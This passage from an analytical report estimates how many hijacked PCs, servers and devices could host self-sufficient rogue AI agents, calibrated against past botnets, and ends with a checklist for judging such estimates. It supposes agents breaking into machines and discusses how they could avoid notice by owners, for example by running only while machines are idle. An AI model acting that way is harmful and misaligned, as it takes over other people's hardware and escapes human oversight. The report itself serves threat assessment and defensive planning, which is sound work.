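Raptor Train peaked at just over 60,000 active devices in June 2023 and has taken over more than 200,000 since (Lumen), so it never had much more than 30 percent of that later total active at once. Mirai infections on home networks often lasted only days, especially when internet providers restricted the affected connections.

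Conficker lasted much longer. Its creators lost control of it in 2009, but six years later it was still on about a quarter as many machines as in early 2009, a decline of only about a fifth each year. Asghari and colleagues found that national programs to help people clean their PCs had no visible effect on the rate of decline. Cleanup seemed even slower than the replacement of PCs running Windows XP.

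An intruder can also lose a whole botnet at once. The Sality botnet had no central server, and each infected PC took instructions from a list of other infected PCs. The malware accepted any machine that answered correctly, which let CrowdStrike begin replacing the real entries on those lists with its own servers in August 2026. This cut the operator off from the more than 15,000 PCs still receiving malicious files.

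Such an operation would be less effective against self-sufficient agents. The Sality program stayed on the PCs, but the operator could no longer send it new tasks. An agent with its own model can choose its next task, so cutting its connection to other agents would not stop it. Relays are more like Sality because they do nothing new until they receive a model's output.

A sudden drop in visible infections can also be misleading. XLab saw Kimwolf fall from 1.83 million daily addresses to about 200,000 after other parties disabled some of its servers. The operators had moved the botnet to new servers, so XLab could no longer see most of the devices. Kimwolf broke into much smaller pieces only after companies that sell access to home connections fixed the weakness it had used to spread (Krebs on Security).

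Because this evidence conflicts, the estimate assumes that an intruder keeps 30 percent of compromised machines, with a range of 10 to 50 percent.

### Hours online

People switch PCs off or let them sleep. Conficker's network traffic rose and fell in a daily cycle that peaked between 2 and 3 p.m. UTC, according to CAIDA, a research group that monitors unwanted internet traffic. XLab notes that owners also turn TV boxes off at night and leave them unused on some holidays.

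Neither source gives average hours online, so this estimate assumes the share of time a machine is online. A laptop awake for 6 hours a day is online 25 percent of the time. An office desktop that runs 9 hours a day, five days a week, is online 27 percent of the time. A gaming PC that is never switched off is always online. For PCs and Macs, the central value is 30 percent, or about 7 hours a day, with a range of 20 to 50 percent.

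Servers are online an estimated 95 percent of the time, with a range of 85 to 99 percent. The capable Ollama servers in the SentinelLABS study, many of them on home connections, were online 87 percent of the time. Because servers are online for more hours than PCs, one server is worth about three PCs of the same speed.

### Whether owners would notice

Many people don't notice ordinary malware. After police disrupted three malware services in November 2025, Europol said many owners of the hundreds of thousands of infected computers had not known about the infection (National Technology News' *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks*). But most malware uses little computing power. In recent years, for example, Sality's main program only watched the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the operator's own.

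A large model puts far more strain on a machine. Qwen3.6-27B with a long context takes up about 20 GB of a 24 GB graphics card. A modern game could then run badly or fail to start, giving the machine's owner an immediate reason to look for the cause. An office PC running the model in main memory might become slow enough for someone to call technical support.

Heat and noise are also hard to hide. An RTX 3090 can draw 350 watts, enough to make the fans louder and warm a small room. Running at that power all month would use about 250 kilowatt-hours and cost about $40 at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner of a gaming PC might blame a game or a dusty fan, but a laptop that is hot and loud while closed is harder to explain.

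Downloading the 13.5 GB model looks less suspicious than uploading it. Many games are larger, so a download of that size is normal on a gaming PC. An upload could take up a home connection for an hour and a half and disrupt video calls. A company that monitors its network could notice either transfer.

An agent could avoid most of these signs by running only when nobody is using the machine and unloading the model when the owner returns. It would then keep more machines but have fewer hours on each. Combining the highest share kept with the highest share online would therefore overstate the pool of home PCs, unless owners rarely check their machines. No one has measured how quickly owners notice a hidden language model, so both shares are assumptions.

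### Low, central and high estimates

The next table lists the inputs. All of them are assumptions, though past botnets provide a rough check on some.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Check against evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, Macs and ordinary servers compromised in a year | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | Conficker and Sality, for PCs |
| AI servers compromised in a year | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | None |
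| Share kept | 10% | 30% | 50% | Raptor Train and Conficker |
| PCs and Macs online | 20% | 30% | 50% | None |
| Servers online | 85% | 95% | 99% | SentinelLABS |
| Compromised ordinary servers with enough free memory, 9 billion parameters | 30% | 50% | 80% | None |
| The same, 30 billion | 10% | 25% | 50% | None |
| The same, 120 billion | 3% | 10% | 25% | None |

Multiplying these figures by the earlier counts gives the number of self-sufficient hosts. The table includes only machines that can generate at least 10 tokens per second.

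| Model size | Machines held, central | Running at one time, low | Running, central | Running, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 1.5 million | 5,200 | 500,000 | 6.9 million |
| 30 billion, sparse | 500,000 | 1,900 | 180,000 | 2.8 million |
| 30 billion, dense | 67,000 | 260 | 34,000 | 630,000 |
| 120 billion | 16,000 | 70 | 12,000 | 270,000 |
| 700 billion | 870 | 15 | 830 | 20,000 |

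The low column uses the lowest value of every input and the high column uses the highest, but the inputs are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, which narrows the range for the sparse 30-billion-parameter model to roughly 12,000 to 800,000 machines.

The estimate excludes phones because they generate just under 10 tokens per second. Lowering the minimum to 1 token per second would add about 2.2 million held phones and tablets at the same central shares, if an agent could get around their restrictions on background apps. Ordinary servers that can run a 700-billion-parameter model slowly would add about 600 machines, assuming an intruder gets enough memory on 2 percent of them.

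### Agents, relays and rented machines

The next table converts the central estimate of the number of hosts into a number of agents, each with 100,000 tokens of context. It assumes that each AI server has eight 80 GB GPUs, that the intruder can use all eight, and that each of the other machines runs one agent.

| Model size | Agents per AI server | Hosts running | Agents running | Share of agents on AI servers |
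|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 160 | 500,000 | 660,000 | 25% |
| 30 billion, sparse | 64 | 180,000 | 250,000 | 27% |
| 30 billion, dense | 64 | 34,000 | 99,000 | 66% |
| 120 billion | 32 | 12,000 | 44,000 | 74% |
| 700 billion | 22 | 830 | 18,000 | 100% |

With the dense 30-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 AI servers make up 3 percent of the hosts but run two thirds of the 99,000 agents. If an intruder usually got a virtual machine with a single GPU rather than a whole server, the total would fall to about 42,000 agents.

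Relay hosts need a separate count, and the sizes of past device botnets are a better guide to it than multiplying assumed shares. The low estimate is 600,000 devices, Mirai's peak size. The central estimate is 2 million, the size of Kimwolf, and the high estimate is 10 million, Google's figure for BadBox 2.0.

The central pool of AI servers and gaming-class machines could serve about 2.3 million relays with the dense model at one task per relay per day, if it ran no other agents. That is slightly more relays than a botnet of Kimwolf's size would have. If only one GPU were available on each AI server, the pool could serve about 630,000.

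Rented machines are a third category, limited by the agent's budget. At the median price in November 2026, each $1 million a month pays for about 700 A100s, which can run 5,600 agents with the dense model. Even a small number of hijacked AI servers would be worth a lot by comparison. Renting enough H100s to replace the roughly 1,000 hijacked servers, at eight GPUs per server and $3.92 per GPU per hour, would cost about $23 million a month.

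### Comparison with the largest botnets

The central estimate of 500,000 machines held when running the sparse model is about a quarter of the size of the Kimwolf botnet. The estimate of 67,000 for the dense model is about the size of the Raptor Train botnet at its peak. Neither number is implausibly large compared with past botnets.

The comparison leaves out the unsuitable machines an intruder would also have to take over. Only about 1 percent of PCs and Macs can run the dense model at a useful speed. If all PCs were equally likely to be infected, an operator would need a botnet of about 4 million, roughly the size of Conficker, to get 45,000 suitable machines. An operator who could pick out gaming PCs would need far fewer.

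Device botnets are even less comparable. Two thirds of the machines infected by Kimwolf were Android TV boxes (Krebs on Security, 2026), none of which could hold even a 9-billion-parameter model alone. A report that an AI agent could build a botnet as large as BadBox 2.0 may be correct as a count of machines that can relay traffic, but it may overstate the number that can run a useful model by a factor of hundreds.

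The central estimate of 1,080 AI servers looks high given how quickly the agent would have to replace them. If companies typically found an intrusion after about 10 days, the agent would need 108 new AI servers a day to maintain that number. If it picked servers at random, at the earlier rate of 175 break-ins per copy, it would need about 19,000 break-ins a day. The estimate is therefore realistic only if the agent can recognize likely AI servers or remains undetected for much longer.

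### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the central estimate for the sparse 30-billion-parameter model, which is 180,000 hosts running at once.

| Input changed | Hosts at the low setting | Hosts at the high setting |
|---|---|---|
| Required model: 700 billion or 9 billion parameters | 830 | 500,000 |
| Share compromised | 18,000 | 550,000 |
| Share kept | 60,000 | 300,000 |
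| Number of suitable machines | 97,000 | 320,000 |
| Share online | 130,000 | 270,000 |
| Free memory on ordinary servers | 150,000 | 230,000 |

The required model size affects the estimate most. If a 9-billion-parameter model became good enough, there would be almost three times as many hosts as for the sparse 30-billion-parameter model and about 15 times as many as for the dense one. If the task required 700 billion parameters, the number of hosts would fall by a factor of more than 200 compared with the sparse model and about 40 compared with the dense one.

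The share of machines compromised is the second-largest source of uncertainty, with a 30-fold range for PCs and ordinary servers. A more precise count of graphics cards would therefore improve the estimate less than better evidence on what small models can do and how many real machines they can break into.

These two inputs are also connected, because a larger model fits on fewer machines but may be better at getting into them and avoiding detection. An analyst who raises the model size without adjusting the other shares may therefore underestimate the number of hosts. The larger model's greater skill could offset part of the fall in hosts, but hardly a factor of 200, since the share of AI servers compromised would have to rise from 0.1 percent to more than 20 percent.

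### Whether a small pool is a real limit

A small pool of hosts can still produce a lot of output. An AI server with eight H100s generates about 1,280 tokens per second in total with the dense 30-billion-parameter model. An M4 Max MacBook generates about 20, or an average of 6 over the day if its owner keeps it awake 30 percent of the time. One such server therefore generates as many tokens as about 200 high-end laptops.

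Moving from the sparse 30-billion-parameter model to a 700-billion-parameter one cuts the number of hosts by a factor of more than 200 but the number of agents by a factor of only about 14. The remaining 18,000 agents would also be more capable. The number of hosts is therefore a poor measure of the most damage agents could do in a week.

The number of hosts matters more for how long the agents can survive. If defenders removed 99 percent of the hosts, 340 would remain from a pool of 34,000, but only 8 from a pool of 830. Those 8 would also be expensive servers whose owners have good reason to check them. The 340 would be spread among homes, offices and data centers, so defenders would have to persuade many more people to act.

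Even a few hosts missed in a cleanup could be used to rebuild the pool if the same kinds of machine remained vulnerable. A small pool therefore makes eradication easier but doesn't guarantee it, and it does little to limit the damage before a cleanup begins. Defenders benefit most from a small pool when they can identify the suitable machines in advance and secure those first.

### Checking someone else's estimate

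Anyone who reads an estimate of how many machines could host an AI agent can test it with these questions.

1. What must the agent be able to do, and has a model of the assumed size done it? An answer based on a 9-billion-parameter model says nothing about an agent that needs 700 billion.
2. Does the memory figure include a long context and all the parameters, not only the active ones?
3. Would the model run fast enough on those machines to finish the task?
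4. Does the count cover all machines in use, or does it rely on yearly sales or a survey of gamers?
5. Does a botnet's size refer to machines or to addresses? Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, gives Sality more than 11 million infected devices. CircleID gives 11 million as the number of addresses over its lifetime, about 700 times the number of machines receiving its files just before the takedown.
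6. Is the count a peak or a running total? Only a running total needs a further discount for machines the intruder has lost.
7. What share of the infected machines could run the model? Ten million TV boxes may contain no self-sufficient host at all.
8. Are hosts, relays and agents in separate columns?
9. Does the number of rented machines come from a budget or from the number of GPUs on offer?
10. Which inputs are measurements, and how much does the answer change with the others? A single number without a range usually hides the share compromised, which nobody has measured for AI agents.
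11. How old is the evidence on model ability? An estimate from last year may require a larger model than the task now needs.
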